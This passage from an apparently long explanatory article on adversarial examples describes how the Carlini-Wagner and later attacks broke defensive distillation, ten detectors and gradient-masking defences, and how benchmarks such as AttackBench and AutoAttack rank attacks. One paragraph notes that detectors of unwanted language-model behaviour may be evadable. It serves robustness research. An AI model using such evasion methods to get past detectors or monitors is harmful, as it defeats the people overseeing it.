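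- *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) calls the attack "one of the strongest attack algorithms so far", which extends the claim to 2022 without new evidence in the same passage.

Vakanski lists universal perturbations under "other" white-box attacks and does not claim they were the strongest. The 85.4% success rate he gives for ResNet-152 was measured on the images used to compute the perturbation, not on new ones. The thesis by Jankovic (2021) groups the two methods together as examples of "state-of-the-art" attacks, but it presents them as candidates for a comparison, not as the two strongest attacks.

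The claim "strongest at the time of publishing" compares an attack with a handful of rivals, and the results mostly support it in L0 and L2. Extending the claim to "strongest so far" requires measured comparisons with every attack published since.

### What the ratings are good for

In defence of the 2018 table, Akhtar and Mian were writing for newcomers to a field with a dozen prominent methods and almost no common tests. The top two entries would have given a newcomer one attack for individual images and one for many images at once, and both became standard reference points. A strict ranking by the size of the change to the image would probably have put universal perturbations near the bottom, although they revealed a weakness that per-image attacks couldn't show. Akhtar and Mian also explained the basis of their marks in the table's caption.

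But newcomers are also the readers least able to tell what the asterisks leave out. A newcomer who wants to know how robust VGG-16 is might choose universal perturbations because of their five asterisks, and then take the 36.0% accuracy that Shafahi and colleagues measured under that attack as a sign of robustness. Yet much smaller per-image changes often considerably reduce the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ImageNet classifier.

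## What attacks on defended models showed

Akhtar and Mian seem to have given the Carlini-Wagner attack five asterisks mainly because it succeeded against defensive distillation. Papernot and colleagues had proposed this defence for any ordinary feed-forward network. Carlini and Wagner report that it had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

### How defensive distillation stopped earlier attacks

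The defence adds a temperature T to the softmax function, which divides every logit by T before turning the logits into probabilities. At T = 100, the logits from the earlier cat example (2.0, 1.0 and 0.1) give nearly equal probabilities of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. Training then takes four steps:

1. Train a first network with softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and keep its probabilities as "soft labels". A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one".
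3. Train a second network of the same size on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Soft labels hold more information than single labels, and the hope was that they would prevent the overfitting that might cause adversarial examples.

The defence instead stopped attacks because of numerical rounding. To make confident predictions at T = 100, a network has to learn logits about 100 times as large as usual. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and found a mean of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. Once the temperature is back at 1, these logits are no longer divided by 100. If the example's logits become 200, 100 and 10, the first probability rounds to exactly 1 and the last is about 3 × 10⁻⁸³, which a 32-bit number can only store as zero. Raising the last logit from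 10 to 20 still gives zero. The gradients of the probabilities therefore round to zero almost everywhere, so L-BFGS and DeepFool have no gradient to follow. In exact arithmetic, the logarithm in cross-entropy would cancel this effect, but it can't recover a probability that the computer has already rounded to zero.

The margin loss avoids the problem because it works on the logits. In the earlier linear example, multiplying the logits by 100 turns the gap of 5 into 500 and the slope of 2 into 200. The boundary is still 2.5 away, and the attack's search for c can find the value it now needs, which is 0.025 instead of 2.5.

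### How much protection was left

All three Carlini-Wagner attacks succeeded on every image against distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the mean change for random targets.

| Norm | Dataset | Undefended | Distilled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| L2 | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
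| L-infinity | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value". That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation nearly doubled the L2 and L-infinity changes the attacks needed, though both stayed very small. On the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, the mean L2 change rose from 0.17 to 0.36, less than half the 0.85 that DeepFool needed on the undefended network. The corresponding L-infinity change fell from 0.0092 to 0.002, but 0.002 is only half a step on the 256-step pixel scale, so it is probably a misprint.

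Papernot and colleagues found that higher temperatures gave more protection. On MNIST, the success rate of their attack fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same steep fall when they reran the saliency-map attack, but temperature had no visible effect on the size of the change their own L2 attack needed to fool the model (correlation −0.05). Higher temperatures therefore made the older attack fail more often without moving the adversarial examples farther from the original images. Carlini and Wagner ran this test only on MNIST, so it doesn't explain the larger changes on CIFAR-10.

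### Distillation also fell to an older attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, had already broken distillation without the Carlini-Wagner attack, using a lightly modified saliency-map attack. The original saliency-map attack treats all changes in the logits as equally important, even for classes whose probability is practically zero, and the large logits of a distilled network make this flaw much worse. After three small corrections, the attack made the network assign the attacker's chosen label to 96.4% of MNIST images by changing an average of 36.4 pixels.

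The same modified attack succeeded on only 86% of images against an undefended network and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. L-BFGS also stops failing on distilled networks once it has a numerically stable objective.

Dividing the logits by the temperature also restores the gradients for the fast gradient sign method, but the attack still failed against distillation, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

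### Ten ways to detect an adversarial example

Since no defence reliably classified adversarial examples correctly, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such schemes from seven papers. They used their L2 attack to push inputs towards wrong labels they had chosen, and considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first doesn't know about the detector and attacks the undefended classifier. The second knows everything about the detector, including its parameters. The third knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has to develop the attack on a substitute trained on other data.

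In the table, "caught" is the share of adversarial examples the detector flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of ordinary images it flagged.

| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | What the fully informed attacker changed | Mean L2 change, undefended to defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | 98.5% caught (MNIST) | Nothing, ran the standard attack on the defended network | 2.05 to 2.26 |
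| Second network that inspects the image | 98% caught (MNIST) | Merged classifier and detector into one function | 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Second network that inspects inner layers | 81% caught, 28% false alarms (CIFAR-10) | Merged classifier and detector | 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Restricted which components could change | – |
| Classifier that sees only a few components | – | Nothing, ran the standard attack on the defended network | Smaller than on an ordinary convolutional network |
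| Principal components of inner layers | First stage: 62% caught, 37% false alarms (MNIST) | No informed attack needed | – |
| Statistical test on a whole set of images | Nothing detected in sets of 100 | No informed attack needed | – |
| Density estimate on the last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Added a term to the loss | 2.05 to 3.81 (MNIST) |
| Disagreement under random dropout | 75% caught (MNIST), 95% (CIFAR-10) | Wrote a new loss covering many random versions | 2.05 to 3.68 (MNIST) |
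| Blurring the image first | 80% no longer misclassified | Nothing, treated the blur as part of the network | No increase |

The second column gives the results of running the Carlini-Wagner attack unchanged, which was enough to reveal weaknesses in some of the schemes. On CIFAR-10, the density estimate rated the adversarial image as more natural than the original 80% of the time. But dropout, which switches off random neurons and checks whether the label stays the same, caught 95% of the attack's examples on CIFAR-10, so an evaluator who ran only this test would have judged that defense a success.

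The informed attack on dropout failed at first too. Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and detector, as they had done for other schemes, but the detector still caught 60% of the examples. Its uncertainty score uses probabilities instead of logits, so no single value of c worked well. The probability-based losses in their first paper had the same problem. A new loss succeeded 98% of the time. Dropout still made the attack harder, because the changes to CIFAR-10 images were about five times as large, at 1.1, though still invisible. Carlini and Wagner consider it the only one of the ten detectors that they didn't break completely.

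An attacker with partial knowledge did almost as well. Against the extra-class defence, examples made on a substitute network succeeded 98% of the time with a mean change of 5.3, compared with a mean change of 5.1 at the same success rate against an undefended network.

Weaker attacks had made several detectors look more effective than they were. The network that inspects inner layers caught 99% of examples from the fast gradient sign and saliency-map attacks but did much worse on Carlini-Wagner examples. The principal-component detector worked on MNIST only because the attack had slightly changed the border pixels, which are almost always black in images of handwritten digits.

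Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild most of the defences, because seven of the ten had no released code. They found the inner-layer detector very hard to train, so the original may have been somewhat better than their copy. The quality of the copies is less of a concern for the other detectors, because several copies reproduced the published results against weak attacks before failing against the informed attack.

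### Defences that hide the gradient

By 2018, many researchers were testing new defences against strong iterative attacks, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and some defences appeared to withstand them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner investigated why in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined all nine defences at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that were said to be robust to white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof of it. Seven relied on gradient masking built into their design.

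The masking took three forms. Some defences included a step with no usable gradient, such as replacing pixel values with coarse codes. Others added randomness, so that a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. The rest passed the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues countered the first by using a smooth approximation of the unusable step when computing gradients, the second by averaging over the randomness, and the third by rewriting the problem in different variables. With these changes, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

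| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse pixel codes | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Coarse pixel codes with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, strongest versions | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the image first | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
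| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

With adversarial training alone, a model kept about 50% accuracy at the perturbation budget used to test the coarse pixel codes. Adding the codes lowered this to 30%, because the model had trained against an attack that the codes made weak. The original evaluation contained a warning sign, since examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

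The partial success, on 45% of images, was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the closest one an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, so a perfect version of the defence would have failed completely. The actual defence blocked some attacks partly because its search for the closest image was imprecise.

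Cascade adversarial training is the exception in the table. Its inventors had evaluated it properly with the Carlini-Wagner attack and claimed only 16% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't lower that figure. An unmodified attack can therefore give an accurate estimate of robustness when the defence leaves the gradients intact.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

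By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and broke all of them. They sent their findings to the inventors before publication. All but one group replied, and those that did agreed that the attacks worked.

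Several of the original evaluations had included the Carlini-Wagner attack. One defence, *The Odds are Odd*, adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the logits shift too much. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest possible change, which is its main strength on other measures. But this leaves its examples just past the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the label, so this defence catches them easily. PGD examples could also be caught, because the model classified them with unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead made examples with logits like those of an ordinary image from another class, and the detection rate fell from a claimed 71.4% to zero.

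PGD and Carlini-Wagner had also looked ineffective against a defence built on generative models, which score how well each class explains an image. The defence combined three networks, four scores and a good deal of randomness. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four scores had much effect on the label, and that targeting it reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they changed the attack to make an image's internal features resemble those of another class, it also fooled the CIFAR-10 detector every time.

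In another case, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded once it targeted the whole defended model. A defence against L0 attacks compressed each MNIST digit and rebuilt it before classifying it. The original evaluation made adversarial examples for the unprotected classifier and checked whether compression removed them. It reported over 75% accuracy with up to 55 altered pixels. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack on the compression step and the classifier together. The attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model.

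A change to an attack that worked against one defence could fail against a very similar one. A classifier trained with a new loss function had extreme logits, much like a distilled network. Dividing the logits by a constant had helped to defeat distillation, but here it only reduced accuracy from 24% to 18%. Attacking the distances that the classifier actually used to choose a label reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

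Sometimes the original attack had only been badly tuned. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a group of networks trained to disagree with one another, starting from the defense's original evaluation code, which left accuracy at 48%. A larger step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and running the attack for longer reduced it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a second attack that approaches the decision boundary from the misclassified side reduced it to zero.

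A defence can be considered broken even if the model keeps some accuracy under attack. One defence blended each image with others before classifying it, and its inventors reported about 57% accuracy under adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same model without the blending. The remaining robustness therefore came almost entirely from the model's training.

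### What a broken defence proves about the attack

A successful attack is enough to disprove a defence's claim, but ranking the attack requires a comparison with others, and these studies don't provide a suitable one. In the distillation experiments, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded where other, unmodified attacks failed, but the saliency-map attack also succeeded after a few corrections. In the detector study, the informed attackers used only one family of attacks. A fair ranking would require adapting several attacks to the same defence with equal care.

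The later studies also relied less on the complete Carlini-Wagner attack. Athalye and colleagues used PGD for L-infinity limits and a Carlini-Wagner objective for L2. They considered the choice of optimiser far less important than using an iterative attack at all. Tramèr and colleagues mostly built on PGD and sometimes borrowed the margin loss. They used this loss against a set of networks whose combined outputs work like an error-correcting code, with a reported accuracy of 57%. Using the margin loss and removing some unstable calculations reduced accuracy to below 20%, and a few standard refinements brought it below 5%.

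Much of the attacks' strength in these case studies therefore came from fitting the objective to the defence. The Carlini-Wagner attack makes this easy because an evaluator can replace its penalty and leave the rest unchanged, but changing the objective in PGD is just as easy. The Carlini-Wagner margin loss is also a good default, since it still works when the logits are unusually large.

The successful attacks described here were all made for individual inputs, so they are no evidence for the five-asterisk rating that Akhtar and Mian gave universal perturbations.

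### The cost of a proper test

Some defenders had considered stronger attacks but thought them impractical. According to Athalye and colleagues, the inventors of random resizing and padding called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge. PixelDefend's inventors dismissed an attack on the whole system because of the computation it required and the vanishing gradients. Both attacks turned out to be feasible. Athalye and colleagues also argue that a model doesn't become more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

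The objection is stronger as a complaint about research practice. To attack a defence that deliberately scrambled its gradients, Tramèr and colleagues averaged 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps. That is two million gradients per image, ten times the 200,000 gradient steps in Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses. They didn't try further refinements to their attack on the blending defence because each run took so much computation. A small group that proposes a defence may not have the computing power for attacks like these.

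Adaptive attacks are also hard to standardise. Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that would have worked on all thirteen defences, and concluded that such attacks "cannot be automated". Two evaluators can therefore get different results for the same defence if one thinks of a better attack. Standard attack suites provide a common minimum test, but passing one doesn't replace a search for weaknesses specific to the defence. The conclusion about automation dates from 2020 and generalises from thirteen cases that experts worked through by hand, so it is weak evidence about what later software could do.

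Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, write that after a decade of work, resistance to small image perturbations is still largely unsolved and many evaluations still lack rigour. Yet they regard image classifiers as the easy case, because an evaluator can state the perturbation budget and measure accuracy, and automated attacks on images have outperformed people. The success of automated attacks is compatible with the 2020 conclusion if people choose the objective and a program then searches for the image.

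Rando and colleagues argue that with large language models even the objective is unclear, because nobody has formally defined a harmful answer. Human experts still found better attacks than automated methods did. Some newer defences look for signs of unwanted behaviour in a language model's internal activity. Rando and colleagues point out that similar detectors for adversarial images, including those in the 2017 study, later proved vulnerable.

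## Controlled comparisons of per-image attacks

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that works. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how far the Carlini-Wagner attack's results lie above the true minimum, using networks small enough that a program could prove where the nearest adversarial example lies.

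### How close the attack comes to the true minimum

The program, Reluplex, works on networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Given an image, a wrong label and a distance, it either returns an adversarial example within that distance or proves that there is none. If the Carlini-Wagner attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.042, the search next tries 0.021. If Reluplex proves that there is no example within 0.021, that distance becomes a lower bound. Otherwise, the example it returns gives a new upper bound. The search keeps halving the gap between the two bounds until they are less than 0.001 apart.

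Carlini and colleagues trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, which classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly, and a second copy with adversarial training. On each network, they ran a search for each pairing of 10 digits with their nine wrong labels, which gave 90 searches per norm. The norms were L-infinity and L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The table covers only the searches that finished.

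| Network | Norm | Searches finished | Mean Carlini-Wagner change | Mean true minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues exclude the row with only six finished searches and conclude that the attack comes within about 12% of the optimum. The last column averages the percentage for each search, so it doesn't match the percentage difference between the two means beside it. In the bottom row, the means differ by only about 1%.

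Some misses were much larger than average. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, and for one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network it was 21% to 47% smaller, depending on the target. In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a local minimum. A small first step in the right direction fixed this, but random first steps didn't help much.

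The finished searches also covered easier cases than average. On the ordinary network, the Carlini-Wagner attack found a mean L-infinity change of 0.042 for the finished searches and 0.063 for all 90. The gap is unknown for the harder cases, where the search didn't finish.

The largest omission is L2, the norm of the best-known Carlini-Wagner attack. Reluplex handles only linear conditions, and L2 involves squares. Network size is the other obstacle. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Reluplex can take a few hours to check one example on a network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes a later program that was 100 to 1,000 times faster on MNIST, but those networks were also small.

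The study showed that, at least for these networks, adversarial training moved the nearest adversarial examples farther away on average, rather than only making the attack fail. In the 35 L-infinity searches that finished on both networks, the mean true minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. In seven of those searches, however, the nearest adversarial example was closer after training.

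For larger networks, researchers can only compare attacks with one another.

### Attacks that don't need a new run for every c

Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), an L2 attack, avoids the Carlini-Wagner attack's slow search for the constant c by adjusting the size of the change to the image directly. At each step, it uses only the direction of the gradient and sets the change to a chosen length. It increases the length slightly for the next step if the image is still correctly classified, and reduces it slightly otherwise. With adjustments of 5%, a failure at length 1.00 leads to a length of 1.05, and a success at 1.05 brings the length back to about 1.00. The change therefore stays near the decision boundary while its direction improves.

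Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) applies the same idea to the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. While the image is still correctly classified, FMN uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary.

The user has to set a maximum perturbation size for PGD, so finding the smallest change that works requires running it at several sizes. PGD's results also depend on the step size and on the loss, which can be cross-entropy or the margin loss. APGD sets the step size automatically. It starts with large steps, and if progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. Each update also includes part of the previous one.

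### AutoAttack and its rescaled margin loss

Croce and Hein combined APGD with other methods in AutoAttack, which they published in 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

- APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted.
- APGD with a rescaled margin loss, aimed at particular wrong labels.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack related to DeepFool that also steps back towards the original image.
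- Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail. The evaluator doesn't have to tune anything, which removes one common way of accidentally overstating a defence's robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models that had seemed reliable did significantly worse under AutoAttack.

The rescaled loss is called the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. In its untargeted form, the attack tries to raise

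DLR = −(Z_y − max{Zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

where Z_y is the logit of the correct class, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat image with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, this is −1.0/1.9, or −0.53. If an attack changes the logits to 1.4 for "cat" and 1.6 for "dog", the DLR becomes 0.2/1.5, or 0.13.

Dividing by the spread of the logits makes the DLR loss independent of their scale, so it would still be −0.53 if a defence such as defensive distillation multiplied every logit by 100. This matters most for attacks that add the loss to another term, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does with the weight c. A constant factor in the margin loss doesn't affect an attack that uses only the direction of the gradient.

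### How AttackBench scores an attack

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. Every attack was untargeted and had at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, they searched for the smallest budget that worked, within the same limit on passes. If an attack ran out of passes, they kept its best result so far.

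They used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on five models and 5,000 ImageNet images on four. Their score, called optimality, compares each attack with an imaginary one that always finds the smallest change any tested attack found for that image:

optimality = (a·ε₀ − S) / (a·ε₀ − S*)

Here a is the model's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the imaginary attack fools the model on every image. S is the area under the attack's robust accuracy curve between budgets of 0 and ε₀, and S* is the same area for the imaginary attack. A perfect attack scores 1, usually written as 100%, and an attack that finds no adversarial examples scores 0.

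In the invented example from the discussion of strength, attack A found changes of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.12, and attack B found 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.05. The imaginary attack takes the smaller change for each image, which gives 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05, so ε₀ is 0.05. If the model starts with perfect accuracy, each area is the mean change, with anything above 0.05 counted as 0.05. The areas are 0.026 for the imaginary attack, 0.028 for A and 0.040 for B.

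- A scores (0.05 − 0.028) / (0.05 − 0.026) = 92%.
- B scores (0.05 − 0.040) / (0.05 − 0.026) = 42%.

A scores much higher than B, even though B has the smaller mean and is the only one to succeed on every image within 0.05. An attack scores higher for finding small changes, but a wide miss lowers its score no more than a narrow one. The score also depends on the other attacks in the pool, because adding one that finds smaller changes can lower the scores of all the others.

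### Where the Carlini-Wagner attack placed

The table gives L2 scores on the five CIFAR-10 models. Foolbox, AdvLib and TorchAttacks are software libraries. The means for PGD and Carlini-Wagner are calculated from the published scores for each model.

| Attack (source of the code) | Undefended | Certified defence | Adversarial training for unseen attacks | Masked gradients | Adversarial training with augmented data | Mean |
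|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN (Foolbox) | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD (inventors) | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| FMN (AdvLib) | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| PGD (TorchAttacks) | 93.9 | 68.9 | 77.1 | 80.3 | 94.9 | 83.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner (AdvLib) | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner (Foolbox) | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 |
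| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |

The AdvLib version of the Carlini-Wagner attack ranked between 14th and 26th of 42 L2 implementations, depending on the model. On the undefended model it was only 2 points behind DDN, which on its own would suggest that the newer attacks had barely improved on it. More than half of its overall deficit came from the certified defence, a model trained so that its robustness can be proved.

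In L-infinity, the Carlini-Wagner attack did much worse. The AdvLib version averaged 63.0, about the same as fast gradient sign and far below APGD. On the model trained for unseen attacks, it succeeded on every image but changed the images so much that it scored 0.6. The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored 61.7 on the same model. ART's version took up to 2,314 seconds, nearly 300 times as long as fast gradient sign.

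The limit on passes probably explains much of this. When Carlini and Wagner compared losses, they used about 200 times as many gradient steps as AttackBench allows. Their L-infinity attack also has to lower its threshold about 41 times to reach a typical CIFAR-10 result, so 1,000 steps allow about 24 per reduction. AttackBench therefore measures what the attack achieves with a moderate amount of computation, and provides little evidence of how small its changes can get with unlimited time.

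Cinà and colleagues published no L0 or ImageNet scores for the Carlini-Wagner attack. σ-zero led in L0 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and DDN had the top L2 score on both, though APGD tied with it on CIFAR-10. Members of the AttackBench team invented σ-zero and DDN, which is a reason for some caution, but they published their code, and APGD came from another group.

Scores for attacks that often fail seem too high. On the masked-gradient model, ART's Carlini-Wagner attack raised the share of misclassified images only from about 34.5% to 36.9%, yet it scored 58.0. A TorchAttacks version of APGD that made one forward pass and never computed a gradient scored 56.1, although by the score's definition it should have scored zero. The table above therefore leaves out three of the five L2 versions of Carlini-Wagner. The versions it includes succeeded on nearly all images, except that AdvLib's reached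 88.1% on the certified defence and 94.8% on the masked-gradient model.

### Taking attacks apart and recombining them

A comparison of finished attacks doesn't explain which of their parts matter. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, broke eight known attacks down into interchangeable parts:

- four loss functions, including cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner loss, DLR and a plain logit
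- three ways of combining the gradients for different classes, one of which leaves them alone
- three norms
- four optimisers
- a random starting point, or none
- the tanh change of variables, or ordinary pixel values

Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, 568 of them new. Sheatsley and colleagues ran them all for 1,000 iterations on seven datasets. Three contained images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), and the other four described phishing websites, malware and two kinds of network traffic.

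Sheatsley and colleagues first ranked the attacks by the size of the change needed to push a model's accuracy on MNIST below 1%. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed a change of 0.24 on a normalised scale, twice the 0.12 needed by the best attack. It came 69th of the 192 L2 attacks but still ranked highest among the three known ones. DeepFool and FAB came 136th and 137th because they never got accuracy below 1%, although they reduced it steeply with almost no change to the images. The researchers call this "race to 0 % accuracy" a poor measure.

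They therefore switched to a score much like AttackBench's, based on the area between each attack's accuracy curve and the best curve formed by all 576. They also varied how heavily computing time counted. No single attack was best at every budget.

Attack rankings changed greatly with the norm and the dataset. An attack's rank in one norm poorly predicted its rank in another, especially between L0 and L-infinity. Rankings on CIFAR-10 didn't match those on any other dataset, but in L-infinity, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST gave almost the same rankings. Adversarial training could also overturn the order. In L2 on MNIST, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the adversarially trained one.

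Sheatsley and colleagues then compared attacks that differed in only one part. Two of the Carlini-Wagner attack's main choices came out very differently:

- The tanh change of variables lost all 86 of the statistically significant comparisons that involved it.
- Adam was the better optimiser in half of the 503 significant comparisons, more than any other.

The result for tanh fits Carlini and Wagner's figures, in which simple projection gave slightly smaller changes. But most of the 576 attacks combine parts that nobody designed to work together, so a part can do badly on average and still work well in its original attack.

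The test results are also a reason not to rely on DLR alone. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of the paired comparisons, and the Carlini-Wagner loss beat DLR in 81%. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that models trained against cross-entropy attacks may be easiest to attack with the same loss. AutoAttack uses both cross-entropy and DLR, which gives some protection against picking the wrong one.

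### Choices that can change the order

Besides the norm, the dataset and the model, an evaluator makes several technical choices that can decide which attack wins:

- **Budget.** DeepFool and FAB were among the best L2 attacks on MNIST at small budgets but failed the 1% test.
- **Iterations.** Some Carlini-Wagner implementations compute two gradients per step where one would do, so they get fewer steps from the same number of passes.
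- **Step size.** None of the attacks that came first in AttackBench used a fixed step size.
- **Restarts.** In L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 with its inventors' code and 25.6 in ART. ART starts five times by default instead of once, which uses up the passes before the attack can try smaller budgets.
- **Implementation.** In L-infinity on ImageNet, APGD scored 97.0 in AdvLib and 39.1 with its inventors' code. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses DLR by default while the inventors' code used cross-entropy. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the inventors' code did slightly better than AdvLib's on CIFAR-10.
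- **Averaging.** Suppose one attack fools a model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. The average robust accuracy is 50%, but no image withstands both attacks, so the worst-case robust accuracy is zero.

Such choices led to a dispute over DEEPSEC, an earlier testing platform by Ling and colleagues. It ran 16 attacks against 13 defended models and reported 12 measures of the attacks' usefulness. This improved on comparing results from separate papers, because all the attacks ran in one system and readers could look beyond the success rate. But Carlini published a critique of the platform in 2019, and Cinà and colleagues report that it faced significant criticism for implementation flaws. They add that it used one arbitrary budget and had no overall measure for ranking attacks.

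Cinà and colleagues were promoting a rival platform, but their results support the concern about code. They found five programming errors in published attack implementations, some of which made the attacks crash. Running every attack on one platform makes the conditions equal, but the comparison is still unfair to any attack the platform implements incorrectly.

### The standard test in late 2026

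AutoAttack is still the usual test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed L2 and L-infinity budgets. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the benchmark's standard tool, and *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) uses AutoAttack's ranking of models as a reference point for a new measure.

To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs a reduced version of the evaluation, without FAB and with 40 steps instead of 100, which makes the models look about 0.5% more accurate than on the leaderboard. The difference is small, but it could change the order of two closely matched models.

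According to *Auto-ART* (2026), an attack called Margin Decomposition did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It was designed for cases in which one term of the loss dominates the gradient and misdirects the search. An adaptive attack, which is tailored to a specific defense, may do better still.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) propose replacing AutoAttack with groups of minimum-norm attacks. Their program starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the combined result per extra pass through the network. They ran it on 17 defended models to choose the groups, then tested the groups on 13 others.

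At AutoAttack's usual L2 budgets, the new group matched or beat it on all 13 models, and with 12,000 passes per image it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 20.3% and the new group reduced it to 15.5%, but AutoAttack used only 2,204 passes per image there. With 4,000 passes, the new group reduced it to 16.8%, so most of its advantage didn't depend on the largest number of passes. In L-infinity, AutoAttack was still ahead by an average of 0.2 points, and the new group matched or beat it on only five of the 13 models.

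The groups also give an idea of the leading gradient-based attacks in each norm:

| Norm | Main attacks in the group |
|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero |
| L1 | APGD, adapted to search for the smallest change |
| L2 | PDGD and ALMA, with the adapted APGD |
| L-infinity | the adapted APGD, with FMN and PDPGD |

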